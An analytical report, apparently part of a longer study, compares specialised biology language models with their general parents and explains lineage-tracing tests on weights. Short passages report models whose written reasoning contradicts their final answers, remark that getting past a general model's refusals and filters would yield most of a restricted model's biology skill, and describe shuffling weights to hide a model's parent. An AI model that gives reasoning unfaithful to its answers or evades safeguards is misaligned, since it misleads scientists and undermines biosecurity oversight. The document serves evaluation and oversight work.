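In *OwkinZero* (2025), Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues at Owkin, a company that applies AI to drug discovery, skipped the worked examples. They started from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Their question set has over 300,000 question-and-answer pairs according to the abstract, but the breakdown by dataset adds up to 285,716. A typical question asks which of two genes is more active inside a tumour than in the surrounding tissue, or whether blocking a certain protein would change a certain gene's activity.

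OwkinZero's training consisted of a single round of GRPO. An answer could earn up to four points: two for its format, one for choosing an option that existed and one for choosing the correct option. A well-formatted answer that chose an existing option therefore earned 3 if it was wrong and 4 if it was right. The three points these answers share don't affect the advantages, because rewards of 4, 3, 3 and 4 give the same +1, −1, −1 and +1 as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Bigaud and colleagues used groups of ten answers and, unlike FutureHouse, set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero.

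Training the larger model took around 18 hours on eight chips, or about 140 chip-hours, compared with nearly 37,000 for ether0's last round of GRPO.

The smaller OwkinZero averaged 76.8% across the eight question sets, up from 60.3% for the Qwen3 model it started from. But on the one set that Bigaud and colleagues left out of its training, which covers where a drug could bind to a protein, its score fell from 70.0% to 55.5%.

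OwkinZero also outscored larger commercial models, but the comparison is partly unfair because Bigaud and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. GPT-4o therefore scored 9.6% on questions about drug targets, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on questions with two options. The low score reflects OpenAI's safeguards at least as much as GPT-4o's knowledge of biology.

Some of OwkinZero's scores are suspiciously high. The smaller model scored over 99% on two question sets, one of which had only 81 test questions, and such scores are remarkable for noisy biological data. Another Owkin model, trained only on questions about drug effects, scored 91% on questions about tumour tissue, where its parent scored 71%. Bigaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that biological reasoning carries over between tasks. The models might also have learned to exploit some regularity in how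 Owkin constructed both sets of questions.

The models' scores improved more than their written reasoning did. Bigaud and colleagues gave another language model only the reasoning and asked which answer it supported. For models trained on the mixture of question sets, this often differed from the answer the model had actually given. In one example, a model concluded that the answer would be B and then gave A. A scientist who reads such a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer could easily be misled.

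ether0 and OwkinZero learned from questions with known answers. In biology, those answers often depend on slow and expensive experiments. *BioAlchemy*, from April 2026, describes a pipeline that creates more questions with checkable answers from research papers, and a training set of about 345,000 such questions. It was built partly because the biology questions in existing reasoning datasets did not match the topics that biologists now study.

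The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, tried a different approach with rBio. In *rbio1*, a 2025 workshop paper, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model from Alibaba, and used a biological model to score its answers. A question might be whether reducing the activity of gene A in a certain type of cell would change the activity of gene B. If the biological model assigns an 80% probability to an answer being right, the answer earns a reward of 0.8. GRPO can use such fractions as well as ones and zeros.

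In the main test, a small network learned from experiments on three types of human cell and made predictions about a fourth. Those predictions supplied rBio's rewards, so training rBio required no experiments on the fourth type. On PerturbQA, a benchmark of questions about altering genes, the resulting model did about as well as versions of rBio trained on real experimental results, and better by one measure.

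This is an unusual form of distillation because the biological model writes no text for rBio to imitate. What it has learned, including its mistakes, still reaches rBio through the rewards. Istrate and colleagues got better results by rewarding agreement with a gene database first and with experiments afterwards than with the reverse order, so a full description of a model's lineage has to include the order of training as well as the models and data used.

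The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's public announcement, *Reasoning with cells*, is much vaguer than the paper. It mentions "an off-the-shelf language model" without naming it. As with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the technical document was the better source.

### Training on millions of worked examples

Google fine-tuned TxGemma entirely on worked examples. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (*TxGemma*, 2025) converted 66 public datasets on drug development into about 7 million questions with answers, such as whether a certain molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the whole collection, going through it 12 times. The largest TxGemma beat the best model built specifically for the task on 26 of the 66 tasks and came close on another 24.

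Wang and colleagues write that they built TxGemma from "Gemma-2 base models". If "base" has its technical meaning of pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, TxGemma inherited no trained refusals. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models by distillation, so each of the two smaller TxGemma versions also descends from a teacher model, which Wang and colleagues do not name.

Training only on questions about drugs left TxGemma less able to hold a conversation, so Google made a second version of the two larger models, in which only 30% of the training material concerned drugs and the rest was general instruction data. Both versions had the same base models and trained on the same number of tokens, but one is suited to prediction and the other to conversation. The paper also introduces Agentic-Tx, in which Gemini 2.5 can use 18 tools, some based on TxGemma. Agentic-Tx's benchmark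 scores shouldn't count as TxGemma's, because Gemini does most of the reasoning.

C2S-Scale, from the van Dijk Lab at Yale and two Google research groups, represents cells as text. The developers take measurements of how active each gene is in a single cell and write them as a "cell sentence", a list of gene names that starts with the most active. According to vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, the developers fine-tuned the largest version of Gemma 2 on data from more than 57 million human and mouse cells. A user can give the model a cell sentence and ask what type of cell it describes.

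Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* reports that C2S-Scale generated a new hypothesis about the effect of the drug silmitasertib on cancer cells, which experiments on living cells then confirmed. *Cell2Sentence Scale 27B*, a summary of the research, explains that the drug did little on its own. When combined with a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, it increased the amount of certain proteins on the cells' surface that help the immune system recognise abnormal cells.

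The C2S-Scale model card lists Gemma-2 27B as the base model and describes the training as fine-tuning, which makes it fairly clear that the model started from Gemma's weights. The card also describes the model as "built upon the Gemma-2 27B architecture", which is slightly ambiguous because a developer can use an architecture without copying any weights. Some C2S-Scale models are based on Pythia, a different open model, so the family name alone does not identify the parent.

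### Models that read DNA directly

Writing a cell as a list of gene names makes it readable to a language model but loses information, including the exact activity of each gene. In a hybrid, a sequence model processes the biological data instead. BioReason, published in 2025, is an early example for DNA. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that BioReason's developers joined a small Qwen3 model, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, to one of two DNA models, Evo 2 or the Nucleotide Transformer, and left the DNA model's weights unchanged. Training began with worked examples and ended with GRPO, as ether0's did.

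*Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) lists BioReason among the first notable uses of reinforcement learning on language models in biology, and gives predicting disease pathways as one of its tasks. Given a stretch of DNA containing a mutation, BioReason can predict whether the mutation causes disease and write out the steps by which it might do so. It combines two earlier models, only one of which was changed by training. Fesser and colleagues later used the same basic design.

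Evo 2 itself does not descend from a general language model. *From rules to foundation models*, a review of methods for designing gene-silencing RNA, gives its sizes as 7 and 40 billion parameters, which makes the larger version bigger than ether0 or any of the TxGemma models. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 100,000 genomes. They included genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and viruses that infect bacteria, but left out viruses that infect humans as a safety precaution.

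Training from scratch let Evo 2's developers choose a design that suits DNA. A general language model groups characters into tokens that often stand for whole words. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* explains that Evo 2 treats each nucleotide as one token. The model can therefore register a change to a single nucleotide. It can also take in a million nucleotides at once, which matters because a stretch of DNA can affect a distant gene.

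Standard language models are poorly suited to such long inputs because most use attention, a mechanism that compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of the input therefore takes about four times as much computing, and a million tokens would require up to a trillion comparisons at each attention layer. Evo 2 uses a design called StripedHyena, in which only some layers use attention and most do a calculation that needs less computing. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that in the first Evo model, which also used this design, computing needs grew almost in proportion to the length of the input.

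These choices are evidence of Evo 2's lineage. Weights from Mistral's model or Qwen3 would not fit into it, because the vocabulary and most of the layers are different. Someone who examined the published design could therefore tell, even without a statement from the developers, that Evo 2 was not fine-tuned from an ordinary chatbot. The choices also explain why Evo 2 cannot answer a question in English, a task for which BioReason's developers needed Qwen3.

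### From open models to closed ones

The published records give these parents:

| Model | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| ether0 | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | Further training on worked examples and rewards, with DeepSeek-R1 and the specialists as teachers |
| OwkinZero | Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B | Further training on rewards alone |
| rBio | Qwen2.5-3B | Further training on rewards, some of them from biological models |
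| TxGemma | Gemma 2 (2, 9 or 27 billion parameters) | Further training on worked examples alone |
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | Further training on cells written as text |
| BioReason | Qwen3, plus Evo 2 or the Nucleotide Transformer | Hybrid |
| Evo 2 | No general model | Trained from scratch on DNA |

Every model in the table that can answer in English started from a general language model. Fesser and colleagues describe this as the usual practice, writing that reasoning models for biology "are built through post-training". Developers work this way mainly because it costs less. FutureHouse got a capable chemistry model with a few days of training on a few hundred chips, plus the time for its specialists, because Mistral had already paid to train the general model.

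This pattern makes it more likely that closed models were made in the same way, but the developers who publish full records are not a random sample. Many are universities, charities and fairly small companies that could not afford to pretrain a large general model. OpenAI can afford to, and it could put far more biology into pretraining or start from a checkpoint that it never released. TxGemma partly answers this objection, because Google could have trained it from scratch and still chose to start from Gemma 2.

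The sample also includes no products that consist of a general model with different safeguards. Such products rarely appear in this literature because researchers who write a paper about a new model have normally trained one. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards, but someone who had studied only the open models might have wrongly guessed that Mythos was a further-trained version of Fable.

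Owkin trained with only rewards and Google with only worked examples, while FutureHouse alternated between the two and discarded the weights of its specialist models along the way. Because these methods differ, even if a closed model has a general parent, readers cannot tell from the open records how its developer trained it from there.

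## Experiments comparing specialised models with their general parents

Researchers can find out what specialisation adds by giving a specialised model and its parent the same tasks under the same conditions. A comparison with any other model mixes the effect of the extra training with differences in size, age and pretraining. For instance, OwkinZero outscored much larger commercial models, but its gain over the Qwen3 model it started from is better evidence of what Owkin's training did.

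### Biomedical models before GPT-Rosalind

In 2020 it was still unclear whether a biomedical model should have a general parent. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared several small language models, including BERT, BioBERT and PubMedBERT. BERT was a general model from Google, trained on books and Wikipedia. BioBERT started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining on biomedical papers. PubMedBERT, which Gu's team built, started from random weights and was trained only on abstracts, about 14 million of them, from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

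Gu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets for tasks such as finding gene and disease names in text. BERT averaged about 76 points out of 100, BioBERT 80 and PubMedBERT 81. The team concluded that developers should train models from scratch in fields with plenty of text. One advantage is a vocabulary suited to the field. BERT and BioBERT used a vocabulary drawn from general text, so they split "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four fragments, whereas PubMedBERT had a single token for it.

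PubMedBERT scored only slightly higher than BioBERT. It beat BERT by about five points, but BioBERT had already gained about four of those through continued pretraining.

A few years later, most developers of medical language models started from open general models such as Meta's Llama 2, and they usually reported that the extra training had helped. Jeong, Garg, Lipton and colleagues (2024) checked those reports in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models, and two that also read images, with the general models they came from, using the same medical questions for both models in each pair.

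Language models can be sensitive to a question's wording, so a developer who tunes the wording for a new model and reuses it for the old one will exaggerate the improvement. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They also counted a difference as a win only if it was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their parents in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did significantly worse in 38.2%. Most of the improvement that developers had reported seems to have come from how they ran the comparison.

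These results are a useful warning, but they don't reliably predict how a model like GPT-Rosalind will compare with its general parent. BERT was trained on little biomedical text, whereas a modern general model has probably been trained on much of the published literature, so training it on more papers adds less. Developers now also use other training methods. FutureHouse and Owkin rewarded correct answers to scientific questions, and both got large gains over the models they started from. The tests have changed too, from exam questions to long tasks in which the model analyses data with software.

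### GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against GPT-5.5

In June 2026, OpenAI published a direct comparison between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its parent. The scores below are pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. The last column gives the change in average output length.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | 7% fewer |
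| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 | 3% more |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | 5% fewer |

MedChemBench covers the work of a medicinal chemist: reading drawings of molecules, working out how a change in structure alters a drug's effect, predicting potency and toxicity, choosing which compound to pursue and planning how to make it. GeneBench gives an AI agent realistic data from genomics or a related field. The agent has to plan an analysis, check the data's quality, build a statistical model and reach an answer that could inform a decision.

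LifeSciBench draws on the work of practising researchers, from handling evidence to communicating results, and outside experts judged it. LabWorkBench tests whether a model can connect a change in a laboratory procedure with its effect on the experiment, for example to explain why a protocol failed.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the specialised model, did modestly better than GPT-5.5 on all four evaluations. On GeneBench, most of the benefit came from shorter output. GPT-5.5 produced about 119,000 tokens per correct answer and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 about 77,000. At the same price per token, each correct answer would have cost a laboratory about a third less with the specialised model.

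OpenAI designed all four tests with help from industry experts, and used LifeSciBench to guide the model's development as well as to measure its performance. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but when developers work towards a test for months, their model tends to improve more on that test than on the work it represents. The LabWorkBench data are proprietary, so neither model is likely to have been trained on the answers, but outsiders can't check the scores.

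### How much of the gap could be chance

OpenAI gave no margins of error for these scores in the system card, nor the number of tasks in each test. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't tell whether a gap of one or two points means anything. If two models with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ each attempt *n* tasks once, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

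MedChemBench would need around 2,600 tasks for the margin of error to shrink to the size of the gap between the two models' scores. GeneBench would need nearly 9,000, and LabWorkBench only about 340. These figures are somewhat too high, because both models attempted the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison can detect smaller differences. Repeated attempts at each task would also help. Even so, the LabWorkBench gain is the most likely of the four to be real, and the GeneBench gain in accuracy could easily be noise.

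The version of MedChemBench that OpenAI released in November 2026 has 99 questions. If the June version was about as long, a gap of 2.4 points would equal two or three questions, and the margin of error for single attempts would be about 12 points.

Other groups report uncertainty even for tiny benchmarks. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked five general models what to do next at 20 decision points from real laboratory records. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34 to 48) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33 to 49). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the two models effectively tied.

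LifeSciBench supports a firmer conclusion because its size is known. The Daily Pac (2026), a blog, reproduced results from the published version, which has 750 tasks. Graders award points for each criterion an answer meets, and an answer passes with at least 70% of the available points. GPT-Rosalind, presumably the June model, passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. By the formula above, the 10.4-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

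The gap is smaller when the same answers are scored with partial credit. GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 51.9%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. A pass mark can magnify a small improvement. On a 20-point task, an answer with 13 points fails and one with 14 passes, so a model that gains one point on many borderline answers will pass many more tasks. OpenAI's system card gives a third pair of figures, 63.4% and 58.8%, without explaining the scoring. "The gain on LifeSciBench" could therefore mean 4.6, 5.7 or 10.4 percentage points, and customers should ask which figure is being quoted.

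### Knowledge, willingness and tools

Part of the gap may come from refusals, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers some biology questions that GPT-5.5 refuses. If GPT-5.5 had refused 5% of the LabWorkBench tasks and would have solved those as often as the rest, its score without refusals would have been 58.7%, and refusals would explain about 3 of the 7.4 points. OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-5.5 refused, or whether refusals counted as wrong answers. Refusals could have had no effect, especially since these tests concern ordinary research. Scientists deciding whether to apply for access would want to know how much of the gap comes from better knowledge of chemistry and how much from fewer refusals.

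OpenAI's plugins, which guide a model through common analyses, narrow the practical difference further because they also work with its general models. When the trade magazine R&D World asked what changes when GPT-Rosalind runs them, OpenAI's Joy Jiao said that GPT-Rosalind would bring deeper knowledge to interpreting biochemistry results, but that "the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5". This is a fairly candid answer from a company selling the specialised model, and it is consistent with the scores.

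A newer general model can also overtake a specialised variant of an older one. On the published LifeSciBench, specialisation looked valuable compared with a general upgrade. GPT-5.5 passed 5 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5.4, and GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 was twice that. Later general models have made much bigger jumps in medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced the public MedChemBench on 20 November 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) ("OpenAI launches the MedChemBench benchmark to assess AI-assisted drug development") reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from the summer, earned 58.2% of the available points and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%.

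One question required assembling a molecule from a given core and two side groups while keeping an 18-atom ring intact. GPT-6 Astra was right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, producing a ring of only 15 atoms. The newer models did much worse at choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties, where GPT-6.2 Astra earned about half the points. OpenAI cautioned that some of the source papers might have been in the models' training data, and that the results don't establish whether a model can find new drugs.

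The November scores can't be compared with the June ones, because the share of available points a model earns is usually much higher than the share of tasks it answers correctly. Still, a gain of 26 points between general models released within a few months of each other suggests that a laboratory using the GPT-5.5-based Rosalind for chemistry should at least try the newest general model.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, and comparing it with its parent would show whether specialisation still adds anything to a much stronger starting point. OpenAI's addendum for the model has sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences research, the same three areas as in June. It has no separate section on LabWorkBench, where the June model had its largest lead. OpenAI has also not clearly identified the parent of GPT-Rosalind-6, so readers have to guess which general model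 to compare it with.

### The April model and the best of ten attempts

The evidence for the first GPT-Rosalind is thinner. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.4, its possible parent, on LABBench2, a public benchmark of research tasks that include searching the literature, using databases and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of the 11 tasks. If each model were equally likely to win each task, GPT-Rosalind would win at least 6 half the time, so the count alone is no evidence of an overall advantage. The size of the differences could be evidence of one. OpenAI highlighted one task, CloningQA, in which the model has to design the DNA and enzymes needed to copy a gene into another organism. A real improvement on that task would be useful to many laboratories even if the two models did equally well on the other ten.

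Another OpenAI test used unpublished RNA sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies with AI. In one part, the model predicted how well given sequences would work, and in the other it wrote new ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best-of-ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences.

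Taking the best of ten attempts greatly improves an entrant's expected ranking. If an entrant were exactly as good and as variable as the experts, a single submission would land at the 50th percentile on average. The best of ten independent submissions would average about the 91st (10 ÷ 11) and would exceed the 95th with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The prediction result is therefore impressive for a machine, but an ordinary expert allowed ten tries would have a fair chance of matching it.

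The result for new sequences is weaker than it sounds because it uses the best of the model's ten submissions. An ordinary expert's best of ten would score above the 84th percentile about five times in six. The model's typical sequence may therefore have been somewhat worse than a typical expert's, unless its ten submissions were so alike that picking the best made little difference. The comparison also depends on whether the experts' scores came from one try each, which OpenAI did not specify.

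Best-of-ten scoring suits a laboratory that can test ten candidates and keep the best one. It overstates the model's reliability for someone who will act on the first answer. Because OpenAI compared the model with people in this test, and not with a general model, the results can't show how much of the skill came from specialisation.

### General models that design proteins

OpenAI's report of 24 November 2026 on protein design by its general GPT-6 models is based partly on laboratory tests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) ("OpenAI releases GPT-6 protein design preprint") describes two rounds of these tests with the protein company Onava.

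In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind one of five target proteins. For IL-7Rα, a target that is part of an immune receptor, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow those fits. Specialised models then filled in the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target.

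A sequence from one of these specialised models could in principle compensate for a poor shape, so the second round directly tested how well the general models could write sequences. The general models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) showed binding. They also redesigned parts of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. These success rates are much higher than in the first round, but the task was easier because each design started from a protein that already worked.

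The 10.9% is lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for generating protein shapes, but the two figures come from different experiments, and success rates depend heavily on the choice of target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) ("OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6: 35 tested designs bind their intended targets"), 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. With other targets, the overall rate could have been far higher or lower.

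Computer tests allow a more direct comparison. MotifBench tests whether a model can design a protein around a fixed fragment, such as the working part of an enzyme. OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, RFdiffusion with 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 with slightly less. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, while the specialised model DiffDock-L scored 50%. oaoage adds that memorised examples may have raised some benchmark scores.

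OpenAI also still needed specialised software to pick promising candidates, so it hasn't shown that a general model can do the whole job alone. The models remain weak at predicting a full structure from a sequence. A protein that binds its target in a laboratory test may still be unstable, unsafe or useless as a drug.

This is relevant to GPT-Rosalind-6, because any skill it has at designing proteins may come from a GPT-6 parent. However, none of it compares a variant with its parent, because RFdiffusion is not descended from GPT-6.

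General models can also design proteins by running specialised tools, as a human designer would. Adaptyv Bio, which runs an automated laboratory, tested proteins designed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It judged that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. A customer who only wants a working protein has little reason to care whether the skill is in the model's weights or in a tool that the model operates well.

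### Similar scores and common descent

The gaps between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 are small, as one would expect from incremental training. But a small gap would be a sign of descent only if small gaps were much rarer between unrelated models than between related ones.

Models from competing companies often have similar abilities, because the leading companies train similar networks on similar text at about the same time. In the published LifeSciBench results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 51.5% of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 51.9%, a gap of 0.4 points, while GPT-Rosalind was 5.7 points from its own parent. Judged by these scores alone, GPT-5.5 would seem more closely related to Gemini than to GPT-Rosalind.

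Closely related models can also have very different scores, as the smaller OwkinZero and its Qwen3 parent did. A small gap doesn't prove that either model was trained further, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have the same weights and still scored slightly differently.

The claim that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 descends from GPT-5.5 therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's statement. Total scores are a crude measure, though, because two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly while getting only some of the same questions right. Making the same unusual mistakes would suggest descent far more strongly than having the same total.

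### Hazard in a capable parent

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind to vetted organisations partly because knowledge that helps a drug developer can also help someone who wants to cause harm. On each of the four June tests, GPT-5.5, the general parent, achieved between 88% and 94% of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score. If harmful abilities follow the same pattern, which is uncertain, the parent already had most of what makes the specialised model hazardous.

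The two models differ more in which requests they refuse than in skill, and OpenAI also puts filters around its widely available models. Anyone who got past GPT-5.5's refusals and filters would have most of the specialised model's skill without applying for access. Regulators and developers therefore have reason to test the parent model as carefully as the specialised one, with the parent's safeguards switched off.

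SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the general model GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hazardous biology questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks, and was also very good at carrying out protein design workflows.

A small average gain could still matter for safety, because projects in biology have many steps and small improvements in reliability multiply. If a project needed ten steps to succeed in a row without retries, and a model's chance at each step equalled its LabWorkBench score, GPT-5.5 would complete the project about 0.3% of the time (0.558¹⁰) and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 about 1.0% (0.632¹⁰), more than three times as often. The true ratio would probably be smaller, because real projects allow retries and people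 catch many errors. The gain on a particular hazardous skill could also be much larger than the average, or there could be none. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored slightly below its parent on a few of its hazard-related tests.

Both models therefore need testing. The parent needs it because it already has most of the ability and far more people can use it. The variant needs its own tests because its refusals are weaker by design, and because nobody can infer from a gain of a few points in medicinal chemistry how the same training changed its knowledge of dangerous biology.

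## Finding a model's parent from its weights or answers

Outsiders can sometimes identify a model's parent without the developer's help. If they can download the weights of the model and its suspected parent, they can compare them, which gives very strong evidence. If they can only question the model, they can check whether its answers match the suspected parent's more often than those of unrelated models. This evidence is weaker because models can resemble each other for other reasons. Researchers designed these tests mainly to enforce licences and to trace flaws from one model to its descendants, but they can also use them on biology models.

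### How often developers name a parent

Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, lets developers tag a new model with its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models there and found 191,072 declared fine-tuning links, not counting other derivatives such as compressed copies and merges of several models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts parent tags of every kind and reports them for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%).

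Some of the other 70% have no parent, and many are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since only 7.7% of the models had received even one "like". The records don't show how many of the 70% have an undeclared parent, because they contain only what developers chose to declare.

About two-thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and some families run to nearly 40 generations, so a lot of information can be lost down the family tree. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. The earlier *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that cards often name only the model at the root of the tree and omit the immediate parent, so a reader would not know about any training that took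 place in between.

Licences are also a poor guide to ancestry. In about 15% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, the two models had different licences. When developers changed the licence for descendants of Google's Gemma models, they most often chose one without Gemma's restrictions on use.

In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of respondents who publish models and 45.3% of those who reuse them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Both groups relied on metadata and reputation, rather than technical inspection, to check a base model.

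### The undisclosed parent of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built from. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed the tool's internet traffic through a program on a local computer and read the name of the model the tool was calling, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

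Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving it out had been a mistake. Moonshot also confirmed it in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. The company said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

Fynn identified the parent from a leaked label, without any statistics. This worked only because Cursor had kept a revealing name and left the traffic readable, which it soon fixed. The label was less informative about the later training. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model but also describes a stage of continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code.

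It is less clear how much of Composer 2 came from Kimi. VentureBeat quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, as saying that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total computing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. If the first version is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, so most of the training was Cursor's even though the model descends from Kimi.

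### Comparing weights

Each block of a typical language model contains a layer of thousands of calculating units, called hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping the fifth with the nine-hundredth, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers.

Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which unit learns which job. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but is unlikely to reorder them. The fifth unit in a fine-tuned model should therefore still resemble the fifth unit in its parent, while the fifth units of two unrelated models should be no more alike than units in different positions.

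Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They take the same layer from two models and measure how similar each row in one is to each row in the other, using the angle between them. An algorithm then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Finally, they check whether the paired rows are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

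*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*ᵢ²) ÷ [*h*(*h*² − 1)]

Here *h* is the number of units and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit *i* and its partner. Suppose a layer has five units, whose partners in the other model are units 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so *r* = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. If every unit had the same position as its partner, *r* would be 1.

The test doesn't need a sample of unrelated models to establish what would happen by chance. Random starting weights have no preferred order, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. If two models started from independent random weights, every pairing is therefore equally likely, whatever data the developers used. In that case, *r*√[(*h* − 2) ÷ (1 − *r*²)] follows a known distribution, the *t*-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom.

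Zhu and colleagues use that curve to get a *p*-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent. Each block of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units in this layer, so a correlation above 0.02 would rarely occur by chance. They then combine the *p*-values from all the blocks using a standard formula, Fisher's method.

They tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version, which form 210 pairs. It picked out all 69 related pairs, with *p*-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Specialising a general model is therefore unlikely to hide its origin from someone who has both sets of weights.

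Shared training data does not cause a false positive either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the *p*-value was 0.82, so there was no sign of a relationship.

Someone who wanted to hide a model's parent could shuffle the model's hidden units after training. Its answers would stay the same, but its units would no longer be in the same positions as the parent's. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for such cases, which uses two layers whose units must be shuffled together. They match one model's units to the other's separately in each layer, then check whether the two matchings agree. The test has no mathematically guaranteed *p*-value, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked much like those of a test that has one.

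The second test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which blocks it had kept. Someone with the weights of both GPT-4o and GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's "scaled-down" GPT-4o, could use the same test to help settle whether OpenAI made the smaller model this way. If it did, some blocks should match.

Developers can also reuse only some of another model's weights. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a text model with a design from the same family as that of the DNA model Evo 2. Zhu and colleagues found that some of its weights, including the layer that converts tokens into numbers, match those of Mistral-7B, while others do not. An unusual design is therefore weaker evidence of training from scratch than it seems. Such reuse is much less likely in Evo 2 because its vocabulary consists of single nucleotides, and anyone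 who downloaded its weights could check.

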